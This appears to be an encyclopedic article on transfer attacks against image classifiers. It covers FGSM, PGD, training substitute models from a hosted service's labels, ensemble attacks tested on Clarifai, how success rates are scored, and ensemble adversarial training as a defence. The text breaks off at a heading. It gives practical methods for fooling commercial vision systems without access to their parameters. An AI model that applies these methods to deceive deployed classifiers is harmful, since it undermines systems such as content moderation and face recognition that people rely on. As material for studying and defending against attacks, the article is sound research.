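# Transfer attacks on commercial vision systems and adversarially robust models

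## What a transfer attack is and how success is counted

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, although a person would still recognise what it shows. The alteration is called the perturbation. The most direct way to compute a perturbation uses the classifier's internal parameters, which companies that sell image recognition keep secret. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate model, which they can inspect, and then submits the altered picture without further changes to the target model, which they cannot inspect. The attack succeeds if the target model also mislabels the picture.

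Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named and defined adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a picture x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that made the classifier return l for x + r while keeping every pixel within its normal range. They then fed the altered pictures to other networks, and many of those networks also misclassified them, including some trained on a separate half of the training data. Researchers have since aimed transfer attacks at cloud services that label or moderate photos, face recognition, image-matching systems and commercial language models that accept images.

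Success rates vary widely. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares many attacks using the same surrogate and the same limit on the perturbation. Against Inception v3, an older Google classifier, a plain iterative attack had a success rate of 17.7%, while a recent attack called OPS reached 98.7%. That gap reflects better attacks, but studies also differ in the attacker's knowledge, the size of the perturbation and which images they count. The choice of images alone can turn a 10% success rate into 37%.

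### Computing the perturbation

Most attacks start from the model's loss, written J(θ, x, y). This is a number that grows as a model with parameters θ becomes less confident in the correct label y for picture x. The gradient of the loss gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs a single gradient:

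x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Every pixel value moves up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such a small change does so much damage. If the model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the perturbation shifts the output by ε·m·n. A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and the changes to them all push the output in the same direction, so even tiny changes can add up to a large shift.

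The iterative version takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as projected gradient descent (PGD):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π moves the result back to the nearest picture that the budget allows. Under a per-pixel budget, that means clipping each value to within ε of the original. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points inside the allowed region, while the closely related I-FGSM starts from the unaltered picture. Many authors use the two names loosely. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) obtained similar transfer results with both, though PGD was slightly weaker in most cases. Later refinements use the same basic procedure. Momentum, for example, carries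 earlier gradients into each new step.

More steps do not always help against a model the attacker cannot see. Extra steps can overfit the attack to the surrogate, because each one exploits finer details of that model's loss that other models may not share. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) suggested this explanation in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* without testing it, and the pattern has held up. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the iterative attack I-FGSM fooled its own surrogate, a ResNet-50, on 99.6% of pictures, while the single-step FGSM fooled it on 49.2%. On a different network, VGG-16, I-FGSM succeeded on 36.5% of pictures and FGSM on 54.6%.

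### What the attacker may know

Attacks on hidden models fall into three groups according to how the attacker uses the target's answers.

- Query-free transfer uses none. The attacker finishes the picture before the target processes anything.
- Transfer with a few queries begins with a surrogate and then uses the target's answers to improve the picture, to adjust the surrogate or to choose among several surrogates.
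- Attacks built from many queries need no surrogate. They estimate the target's gradient from its answers, or search at random for changes that lower its confidence in the correct label.

*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, classifies attacks mainly by whether the attacker can query the target at all before sending the final picture. The number of queries is a poor basis for classification. Where the target returns a confidence score for every label, some surrogate-free attacks need fewer than 100 queries for many pictures. For targeted attacks where the target returned only its top score, Suya and colleagues allowed up to 100,000 queries.

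Many papers don't distinguish transfer attacks that use no queries from those that use a few, since "black-box" covers both. This confusion can make comparisons between attacks unfair. Suya and colleagues found papers that claimed to beat earlier attacks while allowing those attacks less knowledge than their own, and they overturned one such claim by giving the older attack surrogate models too. A milder form of this problem arises when an attacker prepares ten pictures, tries them all and reports only the one that worked, because that attacker has used the target's answers, even without computing anything from them.

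A study of deepfake detectors, which classify faces as real or manipulated, shows how much this selection can raise the success rate. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors and attacked each from all the others. One attack procedure succeeded on 7.21% of pictures when averaged over surrogates, and another on 19.52%. They then took the most effective result for each picture from either procedure and any eligible surrogate. Surrogates were excluded if they shared the target's exact architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images, which left 60 or 80 candidate versions of each picture, depending on the target. The mean success rate rose to 64.48%. Mamede and colleagues rightly present this figure as an upper bound on vulnerability within their pool of models, since an attacker with one submission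 does not know which candidate to send.

Knowledge of the training data matters too. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows nothing about the target except its training data, and noted that nearly all recent work either makes this assumption or supplies a surrogate trained on the same dataset. That dataset is usually ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Suya and colleagues treated commercial services as the opposite case, where the attacker's data may not overlap with the target's at all, and cited evidence that removing the overlap can sharply reduce success. In the deepfake study, one procedure's success rate was about 19 percentage points higher when surrogate and target shared training data than in otherwise matched pairs. The other procedure's rate was about 22 points higher when they shared an architecture. A rate measured between two ImageNet models is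 therefore weak evidence of how well an attack would work on a service with private training data.

### Any wrong label, or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds when the target returns any incorrect label, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the target returns the label the attacker chose in advance. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) uses a strict targeted condition, under which the surrogate and the target must both classify the clean picture correctly and both give the perturbed picture the chosen label. If the surrogate returns the chosen label but the target returns a different incorrect label, the attack has transferred only in the untargeted sense.

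Targeted success on ImageNet is far lower than untargeted success, and according to the same work, many studies report only untargeted rates for that reason. One competition entry described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) included both kinds of attack. At a budget of 16/255, its untargeted attack had a success rate of roughly 90% or more on many undefended public networks that were not used to create it. The entrants concluded that their targeted attack did not transfer well.

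The rule for scoring an attack can also differ from the attack's aim. Kurakin and colleagues tested a targeted iterative attack that pushes the surrogate towards the label it gives the lowest probability, but they counted any wrong label from the target model as a success.

### Which pictures go into the rate

The usual attack success rate is the share of perturbed pictures that the target misclassifies. Wang and colleagues use this formula. It doesn't require the target to have classified the clean picture correctly, so the target's clean error, the share of unperturbed pictures it already gets wrong, counts toward the attack's success rate.

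In an invented example, a target misclassifies 300 of 1,000 clean pictures. After the attack it misclassifies 370, including the original 300. The usual formula gives a success rate of 37%, but submitting the clean pictures unchanged would have scored 30%. The attack changed the outcome on only 70 of the 700 pictures that the target had classified correctly, which is 10%.

More generally, let c be the clean error, s the share of those errors that remain errors after the perturbation, and a the success rate among pictures first classified correctly. Then:

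raw rate = c·s + (1 − c)·a

In the example, the raw rate is 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.37. Subtracting the 30% clean error from this 37% gives 7%, but the correct answer is 10%. The correction also depends on s, because a perturbation sometimes changes a wrong answer to the correct one.

The effect is largest for targets with high clean error. One target in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues is an adversarially trained model, meaning one trained on perturbed pictures to make it resistant. FGSM scored 40.0% against it and I-FGSM 39.7%, although the two attacks differ by 18 points on VGG-16. Such similar scores would be expected if the model misclassifies close to 40% of the clean pictures. If that is the explanation, the 60.9% that OPS scored on the same model means it fooled the model on about 35% of the pictures first classified correctly.

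Mamede and colleagues count only manipulated pictures whose originals the target classified correctly, so that they don't attribute the target's existing errors to the attack. Li and colleagues selected 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their target models classified correctly. Every target therefore starts with perfect accuracy on the same pictures, but the selection probably favours easy pictures, which may be harder to attack. They reported the targets' accuracy after the attack instead of a success rate, because a target added later might misclassify some of the original pictures.

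Another approach counts only pictures that fool the surrogate. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) includes untargeted and targeted versions of a "transfer rate", the share of these pictures that also fool the target. An attack that fools the surrogate on ten pictures and the target on nine of those ten has a transfer rate of 90%, however many other pictures failed to fool the surrogate.

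Kurakin and colleagues published both kinds of figure for the same experiment, which used 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a budget of 16/255 and two copies of Inception v3 trained from different random starting points.

| Attack | Surrogate wrong, all pictures | Target wrong, all pictures | Target wrong, only pictures that fooled the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Iterative | 78% | 51% | 46% |
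| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 100% | 32% | 13% |

FGSM and the ordinary iterative attack have nearly the same success rate on all pictures, but differ by ten percentage points after filtering. The third attack's apparent success rate falls by more than half, mostly because of clean error. Inception v3 misclassified about 22% of clean ImageNet pictures in these experiments. If all of those errors remain after the attack, putting 32% and 22% into the equation above gives about 13%.

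The success rate also depends on how many labels the target may return. Kurakin and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if the correct label dropped out of the model's five most likely answers, and the filtered rate of the ordinary iterative attack then fell from 46% to 15%. Cloud services that return long lists of labels need a separate rule.

### Budgets and the comparison with noise

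Digital pictures normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change each value by up to 4, a budget of 8/255 by up to 8, and a budget of 16/255 by up to 16. Every picture allowed under a smaller budget is also allowed under a larger one, so a competent attacker does at least as well with the larger budget. In the linear model of Goodfellow and colleagues, going from 4/255 to 16/255 quadruples the change an attack can cause in the output.

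Because real networks are not linear, no fixed factor converts a success rate at one budget into a rate at another. Kurakin and colleagues found that doubling the budget from 8 to 16 raised the number of pictures that fooled the surrogate by less than 1%, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20%. Two budgets may therefore give almost the same result on the attacker's own model but very different results on the target. Li and colleagues and the deepfake study used 8/255, while Wang and colleagues used 16/255, so their headline rates should not be ranked together.

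A larger budget also degrades the image more, whatever pattern the attacker adds, so some of the target's errors may come from degradation alone, which requires no surrogate or optimisation. Adding an unoptimised distortion of the same size tests for this. Kurakin and colleagues define a suitable one, which moves each pixel value up or down by ε at random instead of using the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such noise should usually have little effect because random changes cancel out on average, whereas an attack's changes add up. If random noise produces as many errors as the attack, the surrogate has contributed nothing.

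The first transfer experiments already included this comparison. Szegedy and colleagues tested attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and reported results for random noise alongside them. Perturbations computed on a network with two hidden layers of 100 units produced 21.1% error on a heavily constrained linear classifier, which had 21.2% error on the clean digits and 18.3% with moderate random noise. Perturbations from a network with two layers of 200 units produced a similar 20.3% error on the 100-unit network, but that network had 0% error both on clean digits and with random noise larger than the perturbation.

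## First transfers to commercial classifiers, 2013 to 2017

### Models trained on separate data

An attack on one network might also work on another only because both learned the same quirks from the same training images. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. For each network, they computed the smallest perturbations that made it misclassify the test digits, then gave the altered digits to networks trained on the other half.

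The attacks transferred weakly. Networks misclassified 5.1% to 8.2% of the digits perturbed to fool a network trained on the other half of the data, compared with about 2% of clean digits and at most 2.6% of digits with random noise of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues then enlarged the perturbations from a typical change of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to between 22% and 50%, while random noise of the larger size still caused less than 3% error. A perturbation just large enough to fool the surrogate therefore usually fails on the target, but a somewhat larger one often succeeds. Transfer was much more successful between networks that shared training data, with the enlarged perturbations succeeding on at least 96% of digits between two different architectures trained on the same half.

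The linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues offers a reason why separately trained networks share adversarial examples. If a network behaves almost linearly, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. Any perturbation that points even partly along the target's gradient will raise the target's loss, and a large enough one will change its label. Networks trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a direction computed on one should also work on another. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier suggested that adversarial examples might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every picture, as rational numbers lie close to every real number. That would not explain why separately trained networks share them.

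If the linear explanation is right, different models should also tend to make the same mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues used a deep network to perturb images of digits, then tested them on a simple linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which is strongly non-linear. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the radial basis function network, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant part of transfer but not all of it. In August 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted", although the evidence for that explanation came from small images with ten possible labels.

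### Training a surrogate on a hosted model's answers

In these early experiments, the researchers ran both the surrogate and the target themselves. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked models that ran on the servers of Amazon, Google and MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning online. Their attacker sees only the label that the target returns for each picture and has no large training set. The attacker therefore uses the target's answers to train a surrogate, which Papernot and colleagues call a substitute:

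1. Collect a small set of suitable pictures, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose an architecture that suits the task.
3. Submit the pictures to the target and record the labels it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on the labelled pictures.
5. Make a new picture from each existing one, add the new pictures to the set, and repeat from step 3.

The rule for making new pictures is

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_ỹ(x))

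where ỹ is the label that the target gave to x, F_ỹ is the surrogate's output for that label, and λ is the step size, usually 0.1. Each new picture moves in a direction that strongly changes the surrogate's output, so the target's answer helps to correct the surrogate where its labels are likely to change. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as training pictures, but the surrogates didn't learn from it. The set doubles in every round, and 100 starting pictures become 6,400 after six rounds. The attacker then applies FGSM to the finished surrogate and submits the altered pictures to the target.

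Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, which automatically trained a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They built one surrogate from 150 MNIST test digits and another from 100 digits they wrote on a laptop trackpad. The surrogates reached only 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy, yet MetaMind's classifier mislabeled 84.24% and 78.72% of the digits perturbed with them. An attacker therefore needs neither a surrogate as accurate as the target nor any of the target's training pictures.

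Amazon and Google also trained classifiers on MNIST digits that Papernot and colleagues uploaded, and both classifiers were about 92% accurate. The table gives the share of perturbed digits that each classifier got wrong.

| Queries used to train the surrogate | Amazon, neural network surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, neural network surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
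|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with a more economical choice of new pictures | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation indicated that its classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model. This helps explain why a surrogate of the same kind did so well after only 800 queries.

Discounting every clean error would lower the headline figures for the three services by about one percentage point at most. The perturbation budget matters much more. Papernot and colleagues used ε = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77/255, nearly five times the 16/255 common in ImageNet studies. People can still read a digit after such a change because MNIST pictures are almost entirely black and white. Image degradation alone probably doesn't explain the result either. In experiments by Szegedy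 and colleagues, random noise of about the same size caused at most 5% error on small neural networks and 23% on linear classifiers.

Papernot and colleagues trained their surrogates on hundreds or thousands of labels from the target, so the attack was not query-free. They had also created the targets themselves, on their own accounts and with data they chose, rather than attacking a classifier that a vendor had built for its customers. Later summaries sometimes overlooked this distinction. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, described the targets as "real world image recognition systems". The experiment did show that hiding a model's parameters and training procedure gives little protection when an attacker can collect labels from it and the task is simple.

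Attacks computed on a surrogate could also defeat some defences that stopped direct attacks. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a local MNIST model at ε = 0.15 and attacked it at ε = 0.3. FGSM succeeded on 10.12% of digits when computed on the model itself and on 38.54% when computed on a surrogate. They called this gradient masking because the defence had made the model's gradients less useful without removing its errors. When they trained the model at ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack succeeded on only 1.31% of digits.

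### Several surrogates and a vendor's own classifier

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved from digits to photographs and built their attack without using any answers from the system under attack. They downloaded five ImageNet classifiers, three from the ResNet family, and chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For each photograph, they picked a target label very different from its real subject.

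Perturbation size here is the root mean square, a kind of average change per pixel value, on the 0 to 255 scale. At a size of about 23, untargeted attacks from a single surrogate succeeded on 61% to 95% of pictures, depending on the pair of models, while random noise of the same size caused 14% to 33% error. Perturbations of only 1.2 to 1.6 still fooled the surrogate every time, but the other models kept 84% to 100% accuracy. These attacks therefore needed large changes to transfer, and an average of 23 is more than a budget of 16/255 allows.

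Targeted attacks built on a single surrogate model almost never transferred. At an average perturbation size of about 23, the target model returned the attacker's chosen label for at most 4% of images. Increasing the size to about 31 raised that maximum only to 5%.

To see why untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five models gave to perturbed versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. The region where a model gave the correct label had a similar boundary in all five. A perturbation that crosses this boundary on one model is therefore likely to cross it on another, which is enough for an untargeted attack. Farther out, the models gave different wrong labels, even within the ResNet family. A targeted attack has to reach the region for one particular label, and that region may be elsewhere on the target model. One photograph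 is weak evidence, but a count over more pictures supports the same explanation. When a picture perturbed on VGG-16 fooled two of the models, they gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases. With 999 possible wrong labels, they would agree far less often by chance, but they still usually disagreed.

Their solution was to attack several surrogates at once, on the reasoning that a picture which fools many models is more likely to fool another. For an original picture x and a chosen label y*, the attack looks for the picture x* that minimises

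−log( Σᵢ αᵢ pᵢ(y* | x*) ) + λ · d(x, x*)

Here pᵢ is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the chosen label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d is the distance between the two pictures. The first term falls as the weighted average probability of the chosen label rises. If one of four equally weighted surrogates gives that label a probability near 1 and the others give it a probability near 0, the average is about 0.25, so the attack can still lower the first term by raising the probability on the other three. Liu and colleagues set λ to zero in their experiments and controlled the size of the perturbation through the optimiser's learning rate.

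Each of the five models served in turn as the target, with the other four forming the surrogate ensemble. The table compares the success of targeted attacks at similar perturbation sizes, about 30 for the ensembles and 31 for single surrogates.

| Target | Best single surrogate | Ensemble of the other four models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 2% | 46% |
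| VGG-16 | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 11% |

Since the perturbation sizes are nearly equal, the larger number of surrogates probably caused the improvement. The three ResNet targets gave the highest rates, perhaps because each ensemble used against them still included the other two ResNets. Against an unfamiliar architecture, an attacker would probably get results closer to those for VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. Untargeted ensemble attacks succeeded much more often, on at least 94% of pictures, with smaller perturbations of about 17. *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) found that ensembles also improve untargeted transfer to models trained on other kinds of pictures, including birds and cars.

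Liu and colleagues then tested Clarifai, a company that sold image classification. They did not know its model or its training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. They first submitted the 100 original photographs and judged all the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 altered pictures: 100 untargeted and 100 targeted ones computed on VGG-16 alone, and the same numbers computed on an ensemble of four models. For the untargeted pictures they reported only that most attacks succeeded. For the targeted pictures they gave two rates:

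| Result on Clarifai | VGG-16 alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Labels irrelevant to the real subject | 57% | 76% |
| Labels close to the chosen label | 2% | 18% |

Clarifai returned a list of words for each picture, so Liu and colleagues had to decide what counted as a match, which they acknowledged was "a subjective measure". One success was a picture of rose hips with the target label "stupa", a Buddhist monument, for which Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". Another was a picture of a viaduct with the target label "window screen", for which it returned "window" and "wall". A stricter judge might have rejected the second match, which is looser.

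The larger perturbations in the ensemble pictures weaken the evidence that using an ensemble caused the rise from 57% to 76%. They averaged about 31, compared with about 24 for the pictures from VGG-16. On the local models, random noise with sizes between 28 and 32 caused 21% to 55% error, so some of Clarifai's extra errors may have come from the heavier degradation. Liu and colleagues did not report testing Clarifai on pictures with random noise, which would have settled the question.

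The 18% figure is harder to dismiss. Random noise never produced the chosen label on any of the local models, and the VGG-16 pictures give a rough idea of how often a generous judge would find a match by accident. The test is good evidence that some query-free targeted attacks worked on a commercial classifier, but the rate is imprecise because, with 100 pictures, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 12% to 27%.

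### What researchers believed by 2017

By the end of 2017, many researchers regarded transfer as a general weakness of machine learning. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, had concluded that existing methods were "in general vulnerable" to attacks on hidden models, whatever their structure. They tested transfer between neural networks, decision trees and three other kinds of model, but only on MNIST digits, and the results were uneven. Decision trees misclassified 47% to 89% of digits perturbed to fool other kinds of model, while the neural network misclassified 1% to 38%. *Adversarial Examples*, a December 2017 survey, reported the Clarifai test as a successful attack and credited ensembles with making targeted transfer possible.

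Kurakin and colleagues found that the attacks that adversarial training resisted least well were also less likely to transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, noted that an attacker who trains a surrogate only on their own data "relies somewhat on luck". Querying the target and training the surrogate to imitate it makes the attack more likely to succeed.

There was also evidence against the linear explanation. Papernot and colleagues had found strong correlations between the gradient signs of surrogates and a target on MNIST, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different models on ImageNet were almost perpendicular. The ImageNet result does not quite refute Goodfellow and colleagues, whose argument needs only a small amount of alignment and a large enough perturbation, but it counts against the idea that the models had learned nearly the same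 weights. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found that the path from a picture to its FGSM version crosses many separate linear pieces of the network, which contradicts the assumption of local linearity. The survey *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still described the reasons for transfer as poorly understood.

The Clarifai test involved only one company, so it could not show how other vendors' classifiers would respond. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) later tested the claim about targeted transfer on four cloud platforms. The Clarifai test used 100 photographs, all of which the surrogates classified correctly before the attack, so it could not show whether the result would hold for photographs that were harder for the surrogates to classify. The perturbations also averaged between 17 and 31 per pixel value,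 so the test does not show how well attacks would transfer at the budgets of 8/255 or 16/255 that later studies adopted.

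## Ensemble adversarial training, 2017 to 2019

Papernot and colleagues had found that FGSM fooled one adversarially trained digit classifier more often when they computed the attack on a surrogate than on the classifier itself. This is odd, because an attacker who can inspect a model should do at least as well as one who cannot. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues found the same reversal on ImageNet, explained it, and proposed a new training method. This method was the leading defence against transfer attacks on ImageNet until stronger attacks removed most of its benefit.

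### A model that resisted only its own attacks

Kurakin and colleagues adversarially trained an Inception v3 model on ImageNet, replacing 16 of the 32 pictures in every training batch with perturbed versions. They used an attack called Step-LL, which computes each perturbation in one step towards the label the model considers least likely. They avoided FGSM because it uses the correct label, and a model can learn to recognise that label from the pattern of the perturbation. A model trained on FGSM pictures classified such pictures more accurately than clean ones, an effect they called label leaking.

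At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the adversarially trained model correctly classified 73.9% of images perturbed with the Step-LL attack, compared with 29.5% for a standard model. An iterative version of the attack reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 1.5%. Kurakin and colleagues still expected this model to resist attacks crafted on other models, because iterative attacks transferred poorly.

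Tramèr and colleagues tested this expectation on 10,000 images at a budget of 16/256, nearly the same as 16/255. They also trained Inception ResNet v2, a larger Google classifier, the same way. The table shows error rates under Step-LL.

| Target | Clean error | Attack computed on the target | Attack transferred from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
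| Inception v3, adversarially trained | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The attack caused more errors on the standard models when it was computed on the target model than when it was transferred from another model. After adversarial training, the transferred attack was stronger. It added 14.3 percentage points to the clean error of the trained Inception v3, compared with 4.6 for the direct attack.

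### The degenerate solution

Adversarial training is meant to find parameters θ that minimise

E[ max J(θ, x′, y) ]

where the maximum covers every picture x′ within the budget around x, and E is the average over the training data. Finding that maximum is expensive, so one-step training replaces x′ with the output of a single-step attack. That output depends on θ, because the attack uses the gradient of the model being trained.

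Training can therefore lower the loss in two ways. The model can become robust to all perturbations within the budget, as intended, or its loss can become so sharply curved around each picture that the gradient no longer points towards a damaging perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues called the second outcome a degenerate minimum. It is a form of the gradient masking that Papernot and colleagues had seen in digit classifiers.

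Several measurements on Inception v3 support this explanation. Step-LL reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on the standard model, but only 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average cosine similarity between one-step and iterative perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradient's average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so it had not simply vanished.

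Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained model were also weaker against other models. They caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the standard Inception v3. If the model had only learned to tolerate Step-LL perturbations, the ones computed on it should still have worked as well against a model that was not trained on them.

### The randomised one-step attack

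If the misleading curvature lies close to each picture, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues built this idea into an attack called R+FGSM:

x′ = x + α · sign(z)

x_adv = x′ + (ε − α) · sign(∇ J(θ, x′, y))

Here z is random noise and α, which is smaller than ε, sets the size of the random step. The two steps together stay within the budget, and the attack still computes only one gradient. In the ImageNet tests, α was half of ε and the gradient step targeted the least likely label, as in Step-LL.

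The random step raised the adversarially trained Inception v3's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, and the standard model's from 69.6% to 80.0%. Two gradient steps caused 58.3% error on the trained model, less than the attack that used half its budget on a random direction. The effect was smaller on the trained Inception ResNet v2, where the random step raised the error from 21.4% to 37.5% and two gradient steps raised it to 41.6%.

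R+FGSM helps expose gradient masking when the evaluator can inspect the target, but it transfers poorly. R+FGSM examples computed on Inception v4 caused 31.4% error on the trained Inception v3, compared with 36.3% for plain Step-LL.

An MNIST model trained on R+FGSM correctly classified over 90% of digits perturbed with R+FGSM, but only 18.0% of those perturbed with 20 steps of PGD. In a note added in April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues reported that Wong and colleagues had since trained robust models with a similar one-step attack by tuning the step sizes and stopping training early.

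### Training on other models' perturbations

Ensemble adversarial training takes some of the perturbations from models that do not change during training:

1. Choose two or three models that have already been trained, and keep their parameters fixed.
2. For each batch, pick at random either the model being trained or one of the fixed models.
3. Compute Step-LL perturbations on the chosen model for half of the pictures, and leave the other half clean.
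4. Update the model being trained so that it gives the correct label to both halves.

The model being trained can still distort its own gradient, but this does not affect perturbations that come from a fixed model. Tramèr and colleagues called this decoupling. The model being trained can lower its loss on the perturbed images only by classifying them correctly. Transferred perturbations also fool other models fairly often, so they are a reasonable substitute for the worst case in the training objective.

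Tramèr and colleagues trained three models and later released them publicly. Papers usually call them Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens.

| Trained model | Fixed models that supplied perturbations |
|---|---|
| Inc-v3ens3 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers |
| Inc-v3ens4 | Inception v3, ResNet v2 with 50 layers, Inception ResNet v2 |
| IncRes-v2ens | Inception v3, Inception ResNet v2 |

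Ensemble adversarial training weakened gradient masking. Step-LL reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss on Inc-v3ens3 and 18% on Inc-v3ens4, compared with 7% after ordinary one-step adversarial training. Two gradient steps also outperformed R+FGSM again, as expected when gradients are informative.

### The generalisation argument

Resistance to perturbations from a few fixed models is useful only if it extends to attacks that the model did not meet in training. Tramèr and colleagues supported this hope with a result from domain adaptation, the study of models trained on one kind of data and used on another. Let R̂ be the model's average loss on N training pictures perturbed by known attacks, and R* its expected loss under a future attack. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class H satisfies

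|R̂ − R*| ≤ disc + 2·R_N(H) + O( √(ln(1/δ) / N) )

R_N(H) measures how flexible the class of models is, and shrinks as N grows. The discrepancy, disc, measures how much the future attack differs from the known ones. Any two models in the class may agree more or less often on pictures from a known attack than on pictures from the future attack. The discrepancy is the largest such difference over all pairs of models, averaged over the known attacks. It is small when the same models tend to be robust to both kinds of attack.

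The proof assumes bounded functions and equal numbers of images from each known attack. For simplicity, it leaves out the clean images and the perturbations computed on the model being trained. It does not assume that the future attack stays within the perturbation budget.

The bound's weak point is the discrepancy, which Tramèr and colleagues did not estimate for any real attack. More training images do not reduce it, so the bound can be too loose to be useful against a new kind of attack. The researchers acknowledged that strong formal guarantees seemed out of reach for ImageNet and turned to experiments.

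### Results on ImageNet

Tramèr and colleagues used three surrogates that had not supplied perturbations for training: Inception v4 and two ResNets. They applied five attack methods to each surrogate and to all three together, which gave 20 transfer attacks. The table reports the highest error that any of these attacks caused at a perturbation size of 16/256. The last column uses the clean-error equation from the first section and assumes that the perturbation corrects none of the target's existing errors.

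| Target | Clean error | Step-LL computed on the target | Worst transfer attack | Estimated success on pictures first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, standard | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 37% |
| Inception v3, ordinary adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% | 24% |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% | 14% |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% | 12% |
| Inception ResNet v2, standard | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% | 31% |
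| Inception ResNet v2, ordinary adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% | 18% |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 9% |

Compared with ordinary one-step training, ensemble training roughly halved the success rate of the worst transfer attack and raised clean error by 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points. Inc-v3ens4, which added a third fixed model, was only slightly more resistant to transfer attacks than Inc-v3ens3. It was much less resistant to Step-LL computed on the model itself, because fewer of its training perturbations were computed that way. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from decoupling the perturbations from the model being trained, and that the variety of perturbations contributed only marginally.

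The gains were less consistent on MNIST. For one small convolutional network, the worst transfer error fell from 29.3% to 17.2% with one fixed model and to 14.5% with three. For a fully connected network, the error rose from 32.5% to 38.6% with one fixed model but fell to 29.8% with three.

Ensemble adversarial training did not protect models from an attacker who could inspect them. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, ran targeted attacks directly on an ensemble-trained model, with perturbations of up to 16/255. The strongest attack reduced its accuracy to 1.3%, compared with 0.7% for a standard model. Ensemble training had made adversarial examples harder to find using another model, but had eliminated very few of them.

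The transfer tests were also weaker than the number of attacks suggests. FGSM was the strongest method, the iterative attacks transferred poorly, and attacking all three surrogates together worked no better than attacking them individually. The results therefore held only as long as nobody found an iterative attack that transferred well.

### Stronger transfer attacks

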